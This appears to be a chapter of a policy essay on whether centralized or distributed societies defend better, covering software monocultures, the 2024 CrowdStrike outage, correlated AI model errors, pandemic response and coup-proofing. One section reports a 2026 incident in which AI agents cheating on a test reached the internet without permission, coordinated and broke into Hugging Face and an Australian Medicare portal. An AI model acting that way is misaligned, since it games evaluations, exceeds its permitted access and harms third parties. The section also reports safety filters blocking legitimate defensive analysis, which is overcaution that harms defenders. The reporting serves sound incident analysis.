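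All these designers can decide for everyone, which would often be the hardest thing to arrange in a distributed society. Dziubiński and colleagues consider the case where each node decides for itself whether to pay for protection. A node that protects itself may only send the attacker to its neighbors, so the nodes can end up buying too much protection as well as too little. When the best plan is a star with only its hub defended, the nodes won't choose it on their own, because either all of them protect themselves or none do. *How do you defend a network?* (Dziubinski and Goyal, 2017) studies the same gap between private choices and the common good, and in its model the gap has no upper limit.

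The designer and the hub are also different kinds of center. The adversary can capture the hub, but he can't take over the designer and redraw the network. A society could copy the star by concentrating its protection on a few vital exchanges or power stations while keeping political authority distributed. A single government could also own a network with no hub. The argument for a defended hub therefore supports having one government less than it first appears to, although somebody still has to persuade people at the outer nodes to pay for the hub's defense.

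### Attacks that don't have to travel

A digital attack is about as easy to launch from across the world as from across the street, and an attacker can try thousands of entry points at once. Distance hardly weakens either side, so both α and β in Ko and colleagues' model are close to zero. The model then favors a single defender, even against attacks on many fronts, because its case for several states depended on armies losing strength on the way to distant frontiers. With β = 0, the single state in the earlier example spends 0.25θ to meet a two-sided threat, and two states spend at least twice as much.

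If α is also zero, the outer regions no longer absorb part of the attack for the people behind them. Against an enemy with Δ = 0.6, a defense of 0.60 protects everyone, while 0.59 protects nobody. A single center then has a large cost advantage, but a small miscalculation exposes the whole society.

This reasoning also assumes that the same army can fight at both frontiers at full strength. That was doubtful for cavalry, but it is fairly realistic for some digital defenses. A company that has fixed a flaw in its software can copy the fix to a million machines for almost nothing. But a team rebuilding a hospital's computers can't rebuild a power company's at the same time. If each front needs its own team, the single state in the example must pay for two teams of strength 0.50, which raises its bill to 0.50θ, the same as the minimum for two states. One center therefore seems better suited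 to finding flaws and distributing fixes than to repairing damage in many places.

Goyal and Vigier's model resembles digital conflict more closely, because the attacker spreads through the connections that make the network useful. Dziubiński and colleagues cite research on computer worms whose operators map a network and its weak points before they strike, much as the model's adversary does. *Robust Networks* gives the firewall as a possible example of the defended hub. A firewall filters traffic between a local network and the internet, so an organization can concentrate its protection there instead of dividing it equally among its computers.

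The design in this example can fail if the attacker has a method that the firewall can't recognize. The defense at the hub may then be almost useless, however much the organization spent on it, and the situation is closer to the case with no defenses, in which separate groups do best. A strong hub is therefore better against familiar attacks and separation is better against new ones, but a defender usually has to build the network before knowing which kind is coming. Separation also helps much less if every group runs the same flawed software.

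A defender might try to get both benefits by keeping the network connected in normal times and cutting it into pieces when an attack begins. The model excludes this option because the designer makes all his decisions before the adversary moves. In practice, someone would need the authority to cut the links and would have to notice the attack and act before it crossed them.

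## What is division worth when all the parts share a weakness?

Holland could keep fighting in 1672 because the collapse of three other provinces did not bring it down too. Having many centers protects a society only if they fail separately. When separate parts fail at once because they share a weakness, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. Ten provinces, each with its own government and police force, may still have such a weakness if they all run on the same software.

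### Ten parts and one flaw

A small calculation gives an idea of how much depends on this. All the inputs are invented. A central state faces an attack that brings it down with probability 0.20. A distributed society has ten parts and collapses if at least six of them fall. Each part is weaker than the central state and falls with probability 0.30. If the parts fall independently, the probability that exactly k of them fall is

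C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k parts out of ten. There are 210 ways to pick six, so the probability that exactly six fall is 210 × 0.000729 × 0.2401, or about 0.0368.

| Parts that fall | Ways to pick them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 210 | 0.0368 |
| 7 | 120 | 0.0090 |
| 8 | 45 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| **6 or more** | | **0.047** |

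The distributed society's risk is less than a quarter of the central state's, even though each of its parts is easier to bring down.

Now add a 15 percent chance that the attacker finds one flaw that takes all ten parts. In those cases the society certainly collapses, and in the other 85 percent it faces the same risk as before:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.047 = 0.19

The shared weakness removes nearly all of the advantage of division. Strengthening the provinces one by one would hardly help, because the risk would still be 0.15 even if no province ever fell on its own.

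The comparison is fair only if the central state doesn't have the same flaw. If it does, and the figure of 0.20 excludes the risk from that flaw, the state's total risk rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.32, and the distributed society's risk is still much lower.

The advantage can also disappear without any shared flaw. If poor coordination raises each part's risk from 0.30 to about 0.42, the same calculation gives the society a risk of 0.20. Avoiding shared systems could cause that poor coordination, since provinces with incompatible radios and databases can't easily help one another. In this example, if the society fixed its coordination by adopting common systems and accepted the 15 percent risk from a shared flaw, its overall risk would fall only from 0.20 to 0.19.

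### The argument over Windows

Computer security specialists have argued about this problem for more than twenty years. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that a software *monoculture*, in which nearly everyone runs the same program, exposes a whole society to a single attack. Their main example was Microsoft's Windows, which made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.

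Geer and colleagues' main point is that redundancy protects against random breakdowns but not against attacks on a shared flaw. A backup generator helps because two generators rarely break on the same day, but a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) can infect both a computer and its backup if they have the same flaw. To protect against worms, a society needs different kinds of computers. Geer and colleagues worried less about unique targets such as airport flight control, where defenders can concentrate their effort, than about the many ordinary machines whose owners know little about security.

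A trade association that had long complained about Microsoft's monopoly published the paper. The paper relied mainly on recent worms as evidence and did not compare the losses of diverse and uniform networks.

In *Monoculture*, an exchange with Geer from the same year, the security engineer Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity costs money, and that an airline doesn't buy as many types of aircraft as it can in case one type has a design defect. This is true, but an airline whose planes are grounded can lease others or put its passengers on a competitor's flights, while a country can't lease another power grid.

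eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* reports a different objection, which Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, raised in a 2004 debate. The Slammer worm had infected a tiny fraction of 1 percent of the machines on the internet and still slowed the network measurably. Charney argued that if so few machines could do that, the world would need millions of operating systems, not just two.

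Schneier (2010), one of the paper's co-authors, still thought monoculture dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* but found three flaws in the analysis. First, computers that run the same system differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of its billion or more possible victims. Second, one system secured by experts is safer than two maintained by less skilled people. Third, a little diversity adds little protection and may even weaken security, because an attacker can pick the weakest component.

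We can roughly check that last claim by extending the ten-part example. Suppose the parts divide equally among several systems, and each system has its own 15 percent chance of a flaw that brings down every part using it. Each part that escapes these flaws still has an independent 30 percent chance of falling.

| Different systems in use | Chance that six or more parts fall | Chance that all ten fall |
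|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.0001 |

Two systems are worse than one if the society needs most of its parts, because a flaw in either system can take out five parts, and the society then fails if it loses just one of the other five. But if the society can rebuild from any surviving part, a second system cuts the risk of total loss from 15 percent to about 2 percent. Schneier's claim therefore holds for some kinds of loss and fails badly for others.

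The table assumes that an attacker can search ten systems for flaws as easily as one. This assumption is too pessimistic about human attackers with limited time, though less so about software that can copy itself and search all ten at once.

### The outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike sent its Windows users a routine data update at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. A bug in the tool that checks such updates had let faulty data through, and Windows crashed when Falcon loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it. Mac and Linux computers were not affected, as Geer and colleagues would have expected.

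Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The outage still grounded flights and interrupted hospital care, and *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, calls it potentially one of the largest in history. According to Microsoft, the effects were so broad because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. Market share is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a shared weakness, as Charney's example of the Slammer worm had already suggested.

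CrowdStrike's customer list is even more relevant to a distributed society. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that 298 of the Fortune 500 companies and 43 of the 50 US states used CrowdStrike. Most of the state governments that could carry on without Washington therefore relied on the same supplier to protect at least some of their computers. Not every customer's essential machines crashed in the outage, but there are clearly fewer than fifty state governments that would fail independently.

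The best measurements of the CrowdStrike outage come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34 percent. The team had already been scanning hospitals' internet services to detect ransomware. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring and staff access to health records. The study relied on scans from outside, did not confirm the outages with hospital staff, and covered only hospitals that used one company's records software. But coincidence can't explain much of the result, since one of the study's two measures jumped from about 6 failures a day to 128.

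CrowdStrike's review also indicates why the fault reached so many machines so quickly. The company released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates about new attack methods skipped these precautions because they had to go out fast. The company has since promised to stagger them too. Staggering limits the damage from a bad update, but the last machines in line wait longer for protection against a new attack.

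### From a crash to a capture

An attacker who controls a supplier's updates can capture its customers' computers, keeping them running for his own use rather than crashing them, which would make them useless to him. Russian intelligence did something like this in 2020, when it hid a back door in an update to network software from SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, but the spies exploited only about a hundred companies and nine US federal agencies, so they had far more access than they had people to use it. An AI system that could run many copies of itself might not have that limitation.

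AI models could create a similar opening in legally independent offices. For example, a hundred local tax offices might each have their own director and budget but all use one AI model to decide which returns to investigate. Weber's conqueror had to replace the top officials, but someone who altered this model could redirect investigations at all hundred offices without replacing any of the directors or alerting them.

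How much a captor would gain depends on how many decisions the offices leave to the model. The best recent figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 80 percent of respondents were using AI agents, but only 2 percent had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents recommend an action, and a person decides. Capturing a popular model would therefore not yet give anyone control of Britain's banks, although people who approve hundreds of recommendations a day may not check them closely.

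### A few suppliers for everyone

The same survey found that firms depended heavily on a few companies. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 percent of the supplier relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of AI models for 54 percent. Many firms called their cloud provider critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving it. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the detailed findings come from 105 firms and describe only those firms.

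The evidence for other sectors is less precise. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that nearly every British public body depends on large American cloud companies. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) reports that about half of England's National Health Service trusts have access to AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays. These trusts may not all use the same tool, and a hospital whose tool fails still has its radiologists if it has kept enough of them.

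The rating agency Moody's calls the problem "systemic dependency". Its analysts warn that an outage at one major AI provider could spread across many banks at once, and they suggest using several providers or open-source models (Eastern Eye, *Why Moody's is warning banks not to become too dependent on AI giants*, 2026).

Some of this concentration comes from the technology itself. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), an AI safety researcher observes that developers make AI more capable by adding computing power, data and electricity, so the strongest systems run in ever larger data centers that few can afford. He thinks society can still choose to distribute power over AI, and that no party "should have a monopoly on intelligence".

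Distributing ownership would help against a single owner who abused his position, but it would not necessarily remove a shared flaw. Suppose a thousand towns each run their own copy of the same openly published model. No company can switch it off or secretly change it for all of them. But every copy would have any weakness that came from the model's training, and no one could repair all of them at once.

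### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying language models from several companies protects against an outage at any one of them. Whether it protects against mistakes depends on how differently the models behave. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time.

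Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from a smaller company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An office that buys models from two suppliers for safety may therefore be getting nearly the same model from both.

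Models that make similar mistakes are also less reliable at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used a model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself, partly because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. In another test, they simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Random rankings would have left 0.3 percent of applicants without an interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Shared errors can't explain the whole gap, because some applicants really were worse suited to the job.

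*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. These correlations are hard to interpret because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody expected pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Independent human experts would also have correlated errors on this measure.

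*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes this objection more generally, arguing that models can appear dependent just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of questions. But if both always get the easier half right, and each has an independent 60 percent chance on the rest, the figure rises to 76 percent, even though neither has influenced the other and they have not learned from the same source. Kim and colleagues partly avoid the problem by looking only at cases where both models fail, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so one third is probably too low a baseline.

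The cause of the overlap affects a defender's remedy more than the danger. Switching suppliers won't help against an attack that is hard for any model to recognize, but if the overlap comes from similar training data, a model trained differently might catch what the others miss. Such a model need not be worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research that found many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. But an office that chooses on its own has little reason to look for a different model because, as with the shared fleet, it would pay for the model but get only part of the benefit. The paper also cites Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that sharing a scoring system can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off.

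These studies all measured ordinary mistakes, with no adversary involved. An attack designed for one model might work on others either more or less often than the models share ordinary mistakes.

### Is it better to guard one system well?

The strongest argument for common systems is that a few well-funded experts can watch them and fix every copy at once. If such a team reduced the chance of a fatal flaw in the original example from 15 percent to 5, the distributed society's risk would fall from 0.19 to about 0.095. That is much lower than the 0.17 it would face with ten different systems that each had a 15 percent chance of a fatal flaw. But the chance of losing all ten parts would still be 5 percent, compared with about 0.01 percent for the ten different systems.

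Nobody appears to have measured both effects on the same group of computers, so we don't know which is larger in practice. Schneier argues for protecting the systems we already have, but offers no data. The July 2024 outage was widely reported, while the attacks that CrowdStrike's software stopped on other days rarely made the news. Counting disasters therefore makes common systems look worse than they are.

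The outage provides some evidence about repair. Withdrawing the bad update did not help machines that had already crashed, because they could not download a fix. Tully and colleagues note that someone had to repair each one by hand. About 58 percent of the hospital services recovered within six hours, while 8 percent were down for more than two days. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of the company's Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the outage. Patching everyone at once works very well before a flaw takes effect but much less well once the flaw has disabled the machines that need the patch, so an attacker would have a strong reason to disable them before a patch arrives.

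A society can get some of the benefits of diversity without building many different versions of each system. Windows Vista, which Microsoft began releasing in late 2006, varied where programs sat in each computer's memory, so an attack that worked on one machine was less likely to work on the next. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt "total vindication" at the company's direction. But varying memory locations can't stop a bad update that every machine accepts as genuine.

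That requires an office to have some way to work without the common system. Britain's financial regulator now expects firms to have fallback options and to understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The fallback has to differ from the main system in the part that fails. A second AI model won't help in a cloud outage if it runs in the same data center, and a paper procedure is no use once the staff who knew it have left.

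## Is a central response a faster response?

Suppose an attacker has broken into one computer network and doubles the number of networks it controls every six hours. After t hours it controls

2^(t/6)

networks. A defense that starts a day late faces 16 times as many footholds, and one that starts three days late faces 4,096 times as many. These numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of how fast a real attacker would spread. Doubling also has to slow down once the attacker runs out of easy targets. But at anything like this speed, a few hours matter a great deal. If a central command saved 12 hours of negotiation but lost 18 hours waiting for reports to reach the capital, it would act six hours later than a committee of provinces and face twice as many footholds.

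Pandemics, computer worms and the AI incidents of 2026 are better evidence of whether centralized or distributed societies respond sooner, because people recorded the dates and sometimes the hours. Early modern tax records and border maps could not show this.

### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

The delay in responding to an attack is the time it takes to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. A single center's clearest advantage is in deciding, because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. It can also act faster if it already commands the people and machines involved. It has no advantage in noticing, because the first signs of an attack usually appear far from the capital.

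A simple calculation shows how much many observers can help. Suppose each of ten provinces watches its own networks and takes ten days on average to notice an attack, with the same chance of noticing it on any day. If the attack hits all ten at once and they notice independently, the first province notices after one day on average. The last one notices after

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 days

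A country with a single monitoring team of the same quality would take ten days. Ten provinces are therefore much faster if the first one to notice warns the others, and some of them are much slower if it keeps quiet. (If they all use the same monitoring software, they may all miss the attack together.)

A centralized state could also employ ten monitoring teams, but its speed depends on whether a local team may raise the alarm without permission. In Wuhan, doctors noticed an unexplained pneumonia in December 2019, and in early January the police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. The mayor later said on state television that he had needed authorization before he could release information. China's government lost weeks before it decided to close off the city, but then moved faster than almost any other government could have. When the authorities closed off Wuhan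 on January 23, they gave its 11 million people only about eight hours' notice.

### Who acted first against COVID-19?

One city cannot show whether centralized countries generally respond sooner. *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) compared up to 31 European countries in the first months of 2020. It recorded how many confirmed cases each country had when its government announced nationwide school closures or a national lockdown. A higher number means a later response. For example, if cases double every three days, a government that acts at twice as many cases as another has waited three days longer.

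The four federations in the sample (Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland) acted later than unitary states of similar population. Countries whose regions had more authority also acted later, and this association was estimated more precisely. Toshkov and colleagues had expected both results, because a federal government may have to bargain with its regions and wait for comparable data from them. Coalition governments, minority governments and second chambers of parliament made no clear difference. This fits the British example, in which a government that needs consent can still act as a unit.

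The evidence on centralization is weaker than it looks, because Toshkov and colleagues tested each characteristic separately and controlled only for population. They added more controls only when testing other variables, not federalism or regional authority. All four federations are rich western countries, and rich countries generally acted later, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from federalism.

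The outcome they measured also favors centralized states, because a federation whose regions close their schools on different days counts as having acted only when the closure is national. In the United States, six counties around San Francisco told residents to stay at home from March 17, 2020, two days before California issued a statewide order, and the federal government never issued a national one. Measuring the first effective action anywhere in a country, instead of the first nationwide action, might produce a different ranking.

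More centralized countries acted earlier, but countries with more effective governments acted later. An increase of one standard deviation in effectiveness was associated with almost three times as many cases when schools closed, equivalent to a delay of nearly five days if cases doubled every three. With controls for national income, hospital beds and the date of the first case, the ratio falls to about two. Toshkov and colleagues suggest that capable governments were too confident that they could handle the disease later, while governments with weaker health services knew they could not. Some of the countries that moved early in the spring, mainly in eastern Europe, then became overconfident and acted late in the autumn.

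They describe all these results as associations, not causes. Plümper and Neumayer are more pessimistic about the whole line of research. In *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, they write that political science theories have done little to explain how European democracies responded early in the pandemic.

### Copying the neighbors

Governments also watched one another. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) followed 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from January 15 to March 30, 2020. About 80 percent adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks in March, although the disease had spread much further in some countries than in others.

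The rate at which countries adopted a policy was 32 percent higher for each additional country in their region that had already adopted it. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of when it acted. This pattern is what we would expect if governments treated their neighbors' decisions as a warning, although neighboring countries may have acted together partly because the virus reached them at about the same time.

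More democratic countries acted more slowly. Each extra point on a 100-point index of democracy was associated with a 6 percent lower rate of adoption. A difference of nine points, one standard deviation in this group, would make the rate about 43 percent lower, but the margin of error runs from about 1 percent to 68 percent. Sebhatu and colleagues did not include a measure of centralization in their main models, so their study can't show whether centralized countries respond faster. It does show that separate governments can converge on a policy within two weeks without anyone in charge. The more democratic ones responded more strongly to their neighbors.

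Governments can coordinate with little effort by copying one another, but copying can also spread a mistake. Sebhatu and colleagues worry that some countries closed too early or too late for their own circumstances because they followed others. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (2025), by Luigi Curini, Gianmarco Daniele and Piero Stanig, examines OECD countries up to March 2022. According to poliscidata's *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*, it finds that governments copied one another's restrictions but not their decisions to lift them.

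Two weeks was quick for a pandemic, but it would be long enough for 56 doublings in the illustration above. Against an attacker that fast, governments would have no time to wait and see what their neighbors did.

### Slammer and Conficker

The Slammer worm of January 25, 2003, spread too fast for any government, centralized or not, to respond in time. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, a worm could spread from one machine to 75,000, roughly the number they counted, in a little over two minutes. Slammer slowed as it clogged the network but still infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

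Network operators blocked the worm's traffic over the following hours, limiting the disruption but acting too late to prevent the infections. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier. Most of the machines that escaped infection were protected by steps their owners had taken before the attack, and a faster decision on the day would have changed little.

Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008, left defenders more time. It infected millions of Windows computers, which checked a changing list of internet addresses every day for new instructions. Security researchers worked out how the worm generated the addresses and began registering them before its creators could use them. In February 2009, Microsoft and other companies announced a joint effort later known as the Conficker Working Group. Its members were volunteers, and none could give the others orders.

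Conficker's authors then released a version that, starting on April 1, could choose from 50,000 addresses a day across more than a hundred national domains. The group had only a few weeks to persuade the organizations that ran those domains to cooperate, and most of them did. *Conficker Working Group: Lessons Learned*, a later review for the US Department of Homeland Security, counted this as the group's greatest success and the millions of computers that stayed infected as its greatest failure.

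The specialists could notice, understand and decide without a central authority because they already knew and trusted one another. They could also act on internet addresses, which fairly few organizations controlled. But cleaning the infected machines would have required millions of owners to act, and volunteers had no way to make them. A government might have done better within its own borders, though few governments had the authority or the staff to clean private computers.

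### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose it was. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Most of the dates below come from a technical report by OpenAI.

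| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test can continue. |
| July 5 | After another alert, staff find that agents have compromised an internal server. They take it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
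| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, which is a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected its data. |
| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to further unusual activity. |
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and find that they are probably investigating the same incident. |
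| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role. |

(Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's question to July 16.)

OpenAI is a single company and could have stopped the tests at any time. It began stopping them five and a half hours after the alert of July 19, which would be less than one doubling in the illustration. But 23 days passed between the alert of June 27 and the discovery that its agents had probably attacked another company. A team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the messages were. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Most of the delay was in understanding what was happening, and having one chain of command did not prevent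 it.

Hugging Face knew much less but acted sooner. Its AI software for sorting security alerts flagged the intrusion the same week. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what it says would usually take days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The headline is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the ten days are counted from the intrusion and, by OpenAI's account, it made the connection only on July 20.

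Having several suppliers also helped. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it ran on its own computers. If a few companies had controlled all capable models, Hugging Face would have had to do the work more slowly or persuade one of them to make an exception.

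But Hugging Face could protect only itself. The agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and only OpenAI could shut them down. A distributed defense can stop an attack at one target after another while the source keeps running. To end the attack, someone has to find the source and have authority over it. OpenAI and Hugging Face found it by comparing the stolen credentials each had discovered. They could do this partly because Hugging Face had published its disclosure before it knew who was responsible.

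### How fast did the agents organize?

For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents. Two of the researchers work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board, and Willison quotes their count of more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

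Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that more than 50 agents posted on the board within a few hours of the first message. Growing from one participant to 50 takes between five and six doublings, so the group grew faster than the footholds in the illustration. The comparison is loose, since posting a message is much easier than breaking into a network. But after one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of agents were using the same method within hours.

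The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test was scored. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people. A system trying to take control would have more reason to hide, so people could take even longer to notice it. But OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for these tests, and it says the monitoring it uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

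We should be careful with OpenAI's account of its own response, because the independent investigators agreed not to examine it. Hugging Face's disclosure supports the date of the attack and the fact that its source was still unknown on July 16. We have only OpenAI's account of the alerts in June and early July, though they don't make the company look good.

OpenAI plans to centralize how it responds by defining which kinds of behavior staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a system or approve restarting it. This should help if people already see the warning signs but don't know whom to tell. It would help less if all reports went to one office that misread them. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since made a simpler change so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

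### When a government learns last

A national government could act on an incident like this only if it knew about it. On June 18, 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew of the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10, at least ten days later and 12 weeks after the access. During those 12 weeks, even a government that could decide within minutes could not have responded unless its own staff had noticed the access.

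Reporting laws can shorten part of this delay. California requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 sets a 72-hour limit. These deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one. In the Hugging Face case, a company could have met even the shortest deadline and still first told the government about the attack more than a week after it began.

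Governments' other preparations are mostly plans for sharing information. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for federal agencies to include AI in their playbooks for cyber incidents. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, goes further and divides the task into detecting a loss of control, escalating the warning, and containing the system. RAND also warns that governments and companies don't agree on what counts as such an incident. Without an agreed threshold, officials may spend the first hours after a worrying report arguing about whether it is an emergency. They may also lack the legal authority to act.

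They may also be able to do very little. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND's Michael Vermeer examined three last resorts against an AI that had already spread around the world: disabling electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialized AI programs to hunt it. He judged that none is likely to work well with existing tools, and the first two could do enormous harm. A quick decision is much less useful if the options left are this poor, so most of the benefit of speed comes before the AI has spread.

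### One country in a fragmented world

A country that gives its central government complete control over the response shortens its own deliberations, but it may still have to negotiate with the government of the country where the attack is coming from. Even the most centralized country cannot order another to switch off a data center. Conficker's opponents needed cooperation from the operators of more than a hundred national domains, and the agents that accessed the Australian portal belonged to an American company.

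Countries have tried to shorten such negotiations before. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct line in 1963. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

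Such a channel could save hours once a government knows that it has something to report. Its value also depends on whether officials use it for unconfirmed warnings. This is hard between rivals because an early warning may reveal a weakness or turn out to be wrong. In the Hugging Face attack, a call between governments before July 20 could have passed on the victim's evidence, but neither government would have known whose agents to stop.

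## Does guarding a state against seizure weaken its defense?

A government that decides quickly still needs forces that obey it and can fight. Rulers who doubt their soldiers will obey often protect themselves in ways that make their armies worse at fighting. Research on these armies is the most direct evidence of how much defense a state loses by guarding against capture.

The *guardianship dilemma* is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Machiavelli made a similar complaint about mercenary captains, writing that a good one pursues his own greatness at his employer's expense and a bad one loses his employer's wars. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

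### Why a strong enemy can keep a general loyal

McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account leaves out the fact that a general who overthrows his government still has to face its enemies. A coup is therefore worth less to him when those enemies are strong.

In their model, a ruler hires a general and gives him an army of strength S, which is his competence multiplied by the resources she allots him. Her own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability S / (S + 1). The state then faces a threat of strength T, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion, and the general defeats it with probability S / (S + T). Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving the ruler is worth b, and losing to either opponent is worth nothing. A coup costs him c whether or not it works. His expected payoffs are

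Loyalty: b × S/(S + T)

Coup: S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c

The table uses b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, the values in McMahon and Slantchev's graphs, and an army of strength 4.

| Strength of the threat | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup | The general's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

The stronger threat reduces the rewards of serving and of ruling in the same proportion, but the coup still costs 0.30. (If a coup cost nothing, the size of the threat would make no difference to his choice.) Rearranging the two payoffs shows that he stays loyal if

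T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)]

Suppose the general is 16 times as competent as the ruler, as in the same graphs. Against a threat of 1, the ruler would ideally build an army of strength 3, but it would turn on her. She therefore limits its strength to about 2.2, which lowers its chance of defeating the threat from 75 to 69 percent. Against a threat of 4, she can safely build the army she would ideally want, which has a strength of 4.

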